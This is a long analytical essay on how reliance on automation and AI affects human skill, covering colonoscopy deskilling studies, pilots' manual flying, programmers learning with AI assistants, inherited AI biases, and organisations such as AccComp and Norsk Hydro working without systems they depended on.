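Endsley and Kiris's result suggests a general trade-off, in which automating more of a task improves ordinary performance but makes recovery from failures worse. This trade-off is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher if a system does more of a given stage of the work or also handles later stages. For example, a program that chooses a treatment is more automated than one that only analyses symptoms.

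The evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, co-written by three of these researchers. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always improves as automation increases and −1 if it always gets worse. The average correlation was 0.51 for ordinary performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after people had to resume the task by hand (nine experiments).

The trade-off looked much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlation was 0.68 for ordinary performance and −0.90 for recovery. But only two of the six seem to have measured recovery, so the −0.90 is weak evidence that this step is special.

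Ranks also don't show how large the effects are. Suppose a more automated system saves 10 seconds on each of 1,000 tasks, but fails once and adds five minutes to the recovery. It still saves nearly three hours. The time saved is worth the delay in an office, but not in an aircraft that will leave controlled flight within a minute. To choose between two systems, a designer needs to know the size of both effects and what happens during the delay.

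Most of the 18 experiments tested students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead tested expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scale nuclear simulator, and didn't find the predicted trade-offs. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, and that researchers can't reliably predict control room performance from simpler experiments.

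Wickens and colleagues replied that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limit what the study can show, and that it wasn't a proper test of the effect. This objection matters because a small study, or one in which the automation failure is too easy to deal with, could miss a real trade-off. But defenders of the lumberjack effect need to say in advance what a proper test would be. Otherwise they could explain away any result from a realistic setting.

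Both groups could agree on a test in which experienced crews use either a system that analyses information or one that also chooses actions. After a long period of reliable operation, the system would fail without warning, and the crews would do the same task by hand. The researchers would decide beforehand how to score recovery and how large a difference would matter in a real plant. If the crews with more automation recovered clearly worse, the trade-off would apply to at least some complex work. If the results ruled out any difference large enough to matter, designers of similar plants would have less reason to limit automation for the sake of recovery.

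Researchers should also give the expert operators some of the simple tasks from the earlier experiments. The two bodies of evidence differ in both people and tasks, so experts might recover well because of their training, or because a control room gives them colleagues, procedures and several sources of information. If experts showed the trade-off on simple tasks, their training alone couldn't explain its absence in the control room.

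The main difficulty is finding enough crews. Each crew can experience a first unexpected failure only once, so researchers have to compare different crews instead of testing the same ones twice. With the usual statistical test, they would need about 64 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. They would probably have to run the same scenario at several simulators and combine the results.

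## Working without the machine after long use

A pilot or a control-room crew has to take over within minutes. A hospital whose software is out of service for a month has more time, but its doctors still have to be able to do the work. People who return to a task after using a machine for it can run into four different problems:

- *Decay*: they once had the skill but have lost some of it through lack of practice.
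- *Never learning*: they started with the machine and never acquired the skill.
- *Adopted errors*: they can do the task but repeat the machine's mistakes.
- *Unwillingness*: they can do the task but no longer want to.

Practice may restore a skill that has decayed, but someone who has learned a wrong rule from a machine could end up practising it. Someone who is merely unwilling to work without the machine may need only better pay or a firm instruction.

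### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can become cancerous. Doctors who find an adenoma in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers, so hospitals use this share, the *adenoma detection rate*, to judge the quality of their work.

Software can now mark possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors worried that it would erode their skill well before anyone had measured a loss, and a European guideline advised caution in 2019. But Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no earlier study of the question. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct evidence on clinicians' skills after exposure to AI except their study.

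The researchers studied four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI software in November and December 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

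Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, but the study was too small to support firm conclusions about these rarer findings.

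The patients in the two periods differed, so the researchers estimated the effect of AI exposure with other factors held constant. They tested each factor separately and kept those significantly related to detection: the patient's sex, being 60 or older, and having alarm symptoms such as bleeding. They also accounted for some doctors finding more adenomas than others. After the introduction of AI, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For a patient with a 28.4% chance beforehand, this means a chance of about 21.5%, which is close to the unadjusted result.

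### What else could explain the fall

An adjustment can only account for differences that researchers recorded. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She also notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which could affect detection considerably. In 37% of cases, the researchers didn't know why the patient was having a colonoscopy.

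Age alone can't explain the six-point fall in adenoma detection. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to produce that fall. The median age fell only from 62 to 59, which suggests a much smaller change in that share.

A bigger problem is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The extra patients may have differed in unrecorded ways that made them less likely to have adenomas. It is less clear that the doctors were more rushed, because they no longer had screening colonoscopies to do.

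Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients whose colonoscopies used AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had found before they had AI, although this difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. If the software helps at all, something else was probably lowering detection both with and without it. The doctors might have been searching less carefully even with the software on, or the patients might have had fewer adenomas to find. Figures for the same months from centres that hadn't introduced AI would have helped distinguish these explanations.

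The fall also varied between doctors and centres. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate had the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at the better centres could just be unusually high rates returning to normal.

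Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary changes over time are an unlikely explanation, because the skills of such experienced doctors wouldn't change much in a few months. But the same reasoning gives grounds to doubt that their skills had decayed. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. A doctor used to the software's marks might search less carefully on a day without them, but still be able to search carefully when it matters.

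The study also didn't test whether detection recovers, because the doctors kept using the software on other days.

### Studies that found no decline

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing recovery. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

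| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed than before they had used it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the less experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start. The group's unadjusted average was higher than at the start, but the three doctors who had initially found the fewest polyps did only 56 of its 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised that average. The less experienced doctors were also gaining experience over about two years, so the trial can't show whether they would have improved more without AI.

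For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to odds 0.76 times the original, or a detection rate of about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a fall of about five percentage points. The AI also didn't help these doctors while they used it, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. If so, they had less reason to change how they searched. A trial limited to polyps of 5 millimetres or more also can't detect a decline in finding smaller ones.

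Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would reconcile the two studies, but nobody measured how the Norwegian doctors performed without AI during the months they used it. The trial found no lasting decline, but it can't show whether there was a temporary one.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study by Okumura and others of more than 4,700 colonoscopies at one Japanese centre. Doctors' detection rate without AI didn't decline after the centre introduced the software, and it improved among those who had started with a rate of at least 25%. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the software, and doctors could have improved over three years for other reasons.

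The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) interprets the same data less favourably. Doctors found more large adenomas in colonoscopies without AI than in those with it, and found invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study was observational, so the group without AI may simply have included more patients with cancer. Still, the letter gives reason to question adenoma detection as a measure of skill, since a doctor could maintain the same rate while finding more tiny adenomas and fewer dangerous ones.

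Together, these studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill is unlikely, at least after months of use. They don't show whether doctors who use AI on some days search less carefully on the days without it.

### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have used automation for much longer than doctors have used AI. Research from 1971 suggested that pilots forget some skills faster than others. Mengelkoch and others trained pilots to fly by instruments, then had them stop flying for four months. Afterward, the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were.

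Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to computers. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying time, most of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it.

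Sixteen pilots flew with different amounts of automation, and the researchers counted how often they strayed too far from their assigned course, speed or altitude. Their hand flying was mostly sound, although only two said they ever practised with the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows pilots how to steer) both off. When climbing away from an abandoned landing, they missed 2 of 32 speed assignments with both off, but 12 of 32 with the flight director and automatic throttle on. This suggests that pilots can have more trouble working with part of the automation than without it.

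The pilots had more trouble with the mental work. When they navigated with older radio equipment instead of the computer, they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they flew by hand along a route stored in the computer, their altitude errors during the descent averaged less than 1,000 feet. All 16 had trained on the radio equipment, but none had practised with it recently. They also struggled to recognise instrument failures after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings.

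Casner and colleagues interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20.0% of the time when the autopilot was flying, and 6.9% of the time when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more while they used automation tended to do worse on the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues therefore suggest that paying attention to what the computer is doing may keep these skills in use. But pilots who are better at navigation might also find it easier to keep their minds on the flight.

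Bainbridge's claim that manual skill deteriorates without use needs qualifying. These pilots had lost less of their manual skill than she might have expected, and more of their ability to work out where they were and what to do next. However, the evidence for decay is indirect, because Casner and colleagues had no record of how well the same pilots had navigated years earlier and didn't test pilots who had never used the computer.

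### Skills that people never learn

Unlike an experienced pilot, who has an old skill to recover, a programmer who learns a new tool with an AI assistant may never acquire the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a program do several things at once. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in a fellowship programme there.

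Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin describe as a 17% difference. People with the assistant weren't significantly faster on average, but they all finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

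The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to find them.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
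| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These differences are large, but the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who asks about concepts may be a better programmer or more curious, and might have scored well anyway. The comparison between people with and without the assistant is much stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned those groups at random. But it covers only one session, followed immediately by a quiz. The people who scored badly might have learned Trio well over a month of using it at work.

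*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round. Since they chose whether to ask, this may partly reflect who needed help. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and others on consultants without a technical background, who did better at data science with AI but lost the advantage when they no longer had AI. The consultants had never learned the skill themselves, so this was not a case of skill loss.

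*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed a stronger pattern associated with AI use improved more slowly, except those who were also on the rosters of two elite international competitions. These elite users may use AI to practise more effectively instead of practising less, or they may be people who would improve under almost any conditions. The records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

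Training with AI can also build skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with polyp-detection software did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference. But the result is plausible, because software that marks a polyp shows a trainee what one looks like, whereas an assistant that writes all the code gives a programmer no reason to work out how the code works.

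*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure what people learn only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover far more people but don't show what they learn. Experiments have repeatedly found that people do better with AI, but their later unaided work stays the same or gets worse. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening across whole professions.

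### Repeating the machine's mistakes

People can also learn something false from a machine. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had participants diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For some participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for others the rule was reversed. Everyone practised the rule before starting, and it was easy to apply.

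Some participants also saw a recommendation from a simulated AI. It was right about every kind of sample except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which it always misclassified.

In the second experiment, with 199 people, participants with the AI misclassified 35% of these 40/60 samples, compared with 6% for participants without it. After the researchers removed the AI, the people who had used it still misclassified 18% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 5% for the others. The people who had used the AI also leaned towards its mistake on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer.

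The third experiment, with 197 people, produced a stronger effect. Participants who began with the AI got 37% of the 40/60 samples wrong while using it and 33% wrong after it was gone. Those who did the task alone first got 7% wrong, but their error rate rose to 37% when they then received the AI's recommendations, so having done the task well by themselves didn't protect them.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors people made after the AI was removed. People may need time to start paying attention again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The results for the opposite samples, with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones, favour the second explanation. These samples should be about as hard to judge as the ones the AI got wrong, but the AI had classified them correctly. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI got only 2% of them wrong after its removal.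 If they had simply been inattentive, they should have made many mistakes on both kinds.

The experiments can't show how long the effect lasts, because participants did the unaided task immediately after the assisted one. Also, nobody told them which answers were wrong, whereas doctors sometimes find out later. On the other hand, few real diagnoses have a rule as simple as counting cells, so a doctor would find it harder to notice that the machine's rule was wrong.

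*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), a later set of experiments by the same researchers, tested whether warnings help. In the first experiment, students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong later misclassified 7% of the 40/60 samples when working without the AI, compared with 19% for students who hadn't read this. That difference wasn't statistically significant, though the warning did reduce errors while the AI was in use. In the third experiment, people who had been warned still made more errors than people who had never used the AI.

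This problem differs from decay because it can affect people who practise constantly. It is also harder to spot in a test of unaided work. Someone whose skill has faded tends to make many kinds of mistakes, so their overall score falls. But in these experiments the mistakes were confined to one kind of sample. If that kind made up only 5% of a hospital's cases, a 33% error rate on them would lower a doctor's overall accuracy by less than two percentage points.

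### Able but unwilling

Some people can work without AI but would rather not. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced developers. In its first study, in early 2025, AI tools made them 19% slower. For a second study, begun in August 2025, it recruited 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience. They listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

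When METR tried to compare developers' work with and without AI, many avoided working without it. More developers than before declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that its new results were unreliable because they probably left out the people and tasks that benefited most from AI.

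None of this shows that the developers had lost their skills. Participants did complete tasks without AI, and METR didn't test whether they had become worse at them. One developer described avoiding work that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. This developer still expected to be able to do the work by hand, and apparently avoided it only because of the extra time.

Pay may explain part of the reluctance, because METR had cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50. But METR thinks developers were reluctant mainly because they expected AI to save them more time than before. The developer with the 20-hour task would have earned an extra $900 by doing it without AI and still didn't want to.

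Shen and Tamkin had a similar problem while testing their experiment. In their first trial run, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. The researchers eventually switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings to make sure people followed the rules.

Unwillingness to work without AI is easier to reverse than a lost skill, at least at first. An employer can require people to do some work by hand, or pay them more for it. But people who avoid unaided work for years get no practice, so they can eventually lose the skill too. Researchers can miss this loss, because if the people who depend most on AI refuse to be tested without it, a study will include mainly those who still work well alone.

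### Which skills can safely lapse

People have let many skills go without much harm. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which freed accountants from raw calculation to work on better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Practising a skill also takes time that people could spend on something more useful. If 100 accountants each practised long division for an hour a week, their firm would lose the working hours of more than two full-time employees for almost no gain.

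It seems reasonable to let a skill lapse if people have a dependable fallback for when the machine fails and do not need the skill to judge its output.

An accountant who has forgotten long division can pick up another calculator if one breaks, and can check an answer by estimating it. But the fallback must not fail for the same reason as the machine. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software is unavailable for one hour in 1,000, and so is its backup. If the failures are independent, both will be unavailable at the same time for only about one hour in a million. If both run on the same servers, they could be unavailable together for close to one hour in 1,000.

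The fallback can also be another person. Not every doctor in a region has to be able to read a scan unaided, as long as enough of them can and the others can reach one in time. This works for a scan that can wait until the next morning, but not for a pilot whose navigation computer fails during a descent.

The second condition depends on how the check works. Someone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, without knowing how to work one out by hand. In colonoscopy, by contrast, the software marks possible polyps, but the doctor still has to find the ones it misses, which takes the same careful search as working without it. Even if the software never broke down, doctors would need to keep this skill until the software missed so few dangerous polyps that a second search was no longer worthwhile. A pilot likewise has to know roughly where the aircraft should be to notice that the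 computer is wrong.

Programming falls in between. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering the exact form of commands to matter less as AI improves, and they left it out of their quiz because people can easily correct mistakes in it. They consider reading code, finding errors and understanding the underlying concepts more important, because programmers need these skills to supervise AI.

People may learn to check work by practising doing it themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who wrote code without help learned the most about finding errors. An experienced programmer who stops writing code by hand may still be able to judge an AI's code, at least for some years. A beginner who never writes any may not learn to judge it, which is close to what the theory of technology dominance predicts for novices. It could therefore be unsafe for a firm's new recruits to skip learning a skill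 that its senior staff could safely give up.

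## Withdrawing a system an organisation depends on

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in Northern Europe, which it calls AccComp. The firm removed software that had been doing work its staff once did, and only then discovered that it had let a skill it needed lapse.

AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees and does accounting for other companies, including fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how much value machines, cars and buildings lose each year. This is difficult because a company's accounts and its tax return can follow different rules. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. In its accounts it writes off €10,000 a year, but for tax it deducts 25% of the machine's remaining value each year. After two years it has written off €20,000 in the accounts and €43,750 for tax. Someone has to record the €23,750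 difference, and do the same for every other asset, or the books will stop matching.

### Years of reliable software

Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then adopted a program made for the job. Accountants entered what an asset had cost and how to write it off, and the program calculated the rest. It produced reports that looked just like the tax office's own forms, and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. The supplier updated the program when the law changed. One experienced accountant said that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

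As a precaution, AccComp made one accountant the program's "key user", who went to outside training and then taught the others. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants, who remained legally responsible for the reports, rarely looked at the explanations. One accountant often stopped listening during training because the program already followed the new rules. Another pasted the program's suggested answers into replies to the tax office.

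The accountants were right that the program made almost no mistakes. Under the checking rule, a check that will find nothing isn't worth making, but the rule leaves out the practice that checking gives. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance each year of losing its software, and that accountants who have stayed in practice would then save the firm €200,000 in errors and consultants' fees. Keeping them in practice is worth €20,000 a year, even if the software never makes a mistake.

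### The removal and the missing allocations

In 2015 AccComp's managers decided to move everything to a single accounting system. The new system had no functions specific to fixed assets, so the accountants went back to working out depreciation in Excel. Neither the managers nor the accountants had fully realised how much the old program did. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, reports that the accountants asked for certain features in the new system but couldn't list everything the old one had done. One remembered talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm decided to leave out, which turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation differences.

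Nobody made these allocations by hand because nobody knew the program had been making them. The key user, who might have known, was unhappy about the decision and left soon afterwards. Months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. It is unclear how long the allocations had been missing, because the 2018 paper says two years but quotes an accountant who says they noticed after one. For the machine in the example, two missed years would leave €23,750 unaccounted for.

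AccComp had to hire consultants from the program's supplier, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. The accountants could still open old client records in an offline version of the program, and they copied its forms into Excel to work out how it had calculated its figures. They studied the regulations and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments for help, and wrote their own manuals. Managers held workshops and sent the accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

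Much of this help came from the program AccComp had removed or from its supplier. If the supplier had gone bankrupt, AccComp would have had no consultants who knew how the program worked, and recovery would probably have taken longer.

AccComp later tried to automate the more repetitive parts of the work again, while expecting its accountants to understand all of it. Rinta-Kahila reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accounting manager still thinks the old software was highly beneficial and that complacency caught the team off guard.

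### How reliance and skill affect each other

People can make a burdensome task easier in two ways. They can do it attentively until they become good at it, which takes time, or they can hand it to software, which helps immediately. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues base their explanation on a pattern called *shifting the burden*, in which a quick remedy weakens a slower one. Someone who drinks coffee instead of sleeping properly, for example, comes to need more coffee. At AccComp the pattern worked like this:

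1. The program did the work well, so the accountants relied on it more.
2. Nothing went wrong, so they became complacent. They stopped following what the program did, keeping up with the law and checking the reports.
3. Their skill faded.
4. The task would now have been harder to do by hand, which gave them more reason to rely on the program.

A similar loop involved the managers. The program made the firm more efficient, so the managers saw little reason to enforce training. They encouraged the other accountants to take outside courses but didn't require it, and they never tested anyone's fixed-asset skills.

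The loop can also distort a firm's estimate of what its software is worth. Suppose a set of reports takes one hour with a program and ten hours by hand, so the program saves nine hours. After seven years without practice, the staff would need 25 hours to do the same reports by hand, so the program now saves 24. The saving has grown only because the staff have got worse at the work, but a manager who compares the two figures might think that the program has become much more valuable.

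This evidence comes from very few people. Only three of the interviewees in the 2018 paper had worked with both systems. By 2023 the researchers had done 25 interviews with 16 people, but only four had experienced the loss of skill first-hand. Nobody had tested the accountants before, during or after they used the program. The 2018 paper reports that they used it for over a decade and the 2023 paper reports seven years, so we can't use the case to estimate how quickly such skills fade.

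The accountants also had different problems. One had plenty of experience with fixed assets before the program arrived but still struggled after it was gone, which suggests her skill had decayed. Another, according to the 2018 paper, had never done the work without the program and so had never developed that skill.

A bad handover could also explain the missing allocations. AccComp replaced the program without a complete list of what it did, and even a skilled accountant might have assumed that the new system made the allocations. But a skilled accountant would probably have noticed sooner that the figures didn't match. Lost skill therefore explains why the error lasted so long better than it explains why the error began.

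### What other organisations could fall back on

To do a task without a system, an organisation needs people who can do it, procedures to follow, data to work from and the authority to make the change. Having three of these may not help much if the fourth is missing. If the chance of having each is 90%, and the chances are independent, the chance of having all four is about 66%.

| Case | People | Procedures and data | Who could make the change |
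|---|---|---|---|
| AccComp, 2015 | Accountants out of practice; consultants from the supplier | Old client records, but no manuals for doing the work by hand | The firm's managers |
| England's exam grades, 2020 | Teachers | Grades that schools had already submitted | The government and the exam regulator |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Current staff and some retired workers | Paper records at some plants; many orders out of reach | Nobody chose it; attackers locked the files |
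| Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2025 | The 45 employees whose jobs it had planned to cut | An existing telephone service | The bank, under pressure from a union |

**England's exam grades.** In 2020 the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Schools submitted the grade they thought each student would have got, and the regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust these grades to keep results broadly in line with earlier years. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reports that the adjustment lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.26%. Students received these results on 13 August, to widespread anger. Four days later, Ofqual (2020) announced that each student would get the higher of the school's grade and the adjusted one.

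Ofqual could do this quickly because it had already collected the schools' grades as an input to the model. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also reissued grades based on what schools had submitted, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. The model was new that year, so no one had lost the ability to work without it.

Withdrawing the model still had a drawback, because it didn't bring back the exams and teachers' estimates were a more generous substitute. Whieldon (2020), in *Top results at A-level almost double under new system*, reports that 14.3% of A-level grades were now A*, the highest grade, up from 7.7% in 2019. If the students were about as good as those of the year before, nearly half of these A*s went to students who would have got a lower grade in a normal year.

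In March 2019, attackers locked the files of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 170 plants, and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups. A senior manager says in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* that, during the rebuild, most of the group had to work for six to eight weeks as if it had thrown away all its computers and phones.

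Most factories could keep running at first because their machines weren't directly connected to the company's main network, but they had lost their customer lists and order books. BusinessLIVE's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the crucial role of technology in the aluminium* (2019) reports that the finance chief's critical problem was finding the orders and the recipes for filling them. Staff at some sites searched wastepaper baskets for printouts. A plant in Belgium carried on almost normally because its sales manager, who distrusted the computer system, printed all the orders every Monday and kept them in a binder.

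Elsewhere the company lacked skills. Some machines were so automated that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand, and retired workers came back to help. Hydro also found that it had removed too many manual controls, and decided that it made sense to put some back, since even an experienced operator can't do much without them. A plant that automated a machine five years ago can probably still find people who ran it by hand, but after 30 years it may not.

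The manual work kept much of the company going, but not all of it. Hydro's short account, *2019*, says that most of its business areas produced close to normal, with a lot of extra work, while the one that makes shaped aluminium products suffered the greatest losses. In many cases production lines had to stop, according to the BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m*. The total cost eventually approached $71 million, according to Briggs's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (2019), written for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery.

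In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to handle calls. It said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The union said that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and within weeks the bank apologised and admitted that it still needed the 45 roles. The workers could stay, move to another job at the bank or take redundancy, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*.

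Even the bank's own figure seems too small to justify the cuts. If an average call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, the work of about nine people on a 38-hour week. The bank may have expected larger savings later.

This case shows less about withdrawing AI than the headlines suggest, because the bank reversed a decision about staff and there is no sign that it switched off the bot. It could keep the workers easily because they hadn't left yet. A year later, it would have had to recruit and train replacements, which is possible but more expensive. Information Age mentions that the payments company Klarna rehired some customer service staff after replacing them with chatbots.

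### Systems that governments cancelled

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled automated systems. In 31 of them, the system had been in use. In another 12, the public body dropped it during development or after a trial. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that seem to have come before any use. In about half the cases, therefore, the organisation had little or no dependence on a working system.

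Most of the 61 cancellations had several causes. Concern about whether the system worked played a part in 31, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19.

The difficulty in these cases was often getting the agency to stop. Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly calculated that people had been overpaid welfare benefits, demanded repayment, and left them to prove otherwise. It ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. The government didn't need to be able to do the system's work by hand in order to stop it, because it could keep paying benefits without sending the demands. It couldn't have switched off the system that paid the benefits so easily. Like robodebt, many of the cancelled systems did work that the agency could go without. They predicted crimes or scored families for risk,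 and a police force or child welfare service could still run without those predictions.

### Why known reversals are a poor sample

All these cases came to light because something went wrong or somebody complained. Redden and colleagues asked experts for examples and searched news reports, official documents and websites, and they say their list may be incomplete. They found that 17 of the 31 cancellations of systems in use involved critical media coverage. But a search that relies partly on the media will tend to find cases the media covered, so we can't tell from this figure how much the coverage mattered. Few governments publish registers of their automated systems, so nobody knows what share of those systems the 61 cases represent.

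The accounting case is also unusual. The researchers went to AccComp to study automation in general and unexpectedly found the loss of skill. They point out that most firms would be reluctant to reveal such a loss.

This kind of selection can mislead in two directions. Suppose 1,000 organisations consider withdrawing a system. Six hundred withdraw it without trouble, and 5% of these withdrawals become public. Another 100 withdraw it with serious disruption, and half of these withdrawals become public. The other 300 decide that they can't manage without the system, keep it and say nothing. Researchers will find 80 withdrawals, 50 of them disruptive. They might conclude that 63% of withdrawals go badly, when the true figure is 14%. They might also conclude that organisations can always withdraw a system if they have to, because the 300 that decided they couldn't are missing from the sample.

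To correct for this, researchers would have to start with a list of systems in use, follow all of them for several years and record which ones their owners considered removing. They would also need to ask the owners who considered removing a system but kept it what had stopped them.

### Weizenbaum on systems that nobody can remove

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried about organisations like the 300 silent ones. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that a computer becomes indispensable once people have built so much around it that they can't remove it without fatally damaging the whole structure. He admitted that this is almost true by definition, but thought it worth saying because it reminds people that introducing a computer may be an "irreversible commitment", even if they could have managed without one at the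 start.

An organisation can come to depend on a system without anyone deciding that it should be permanent. A hospital might adopt electronic records, connect its laboratory to them, stop training clerks to file paper, and then turn the file room into a ward. Each step is sensible given the ones before it, but makes returning to paper more expensive.
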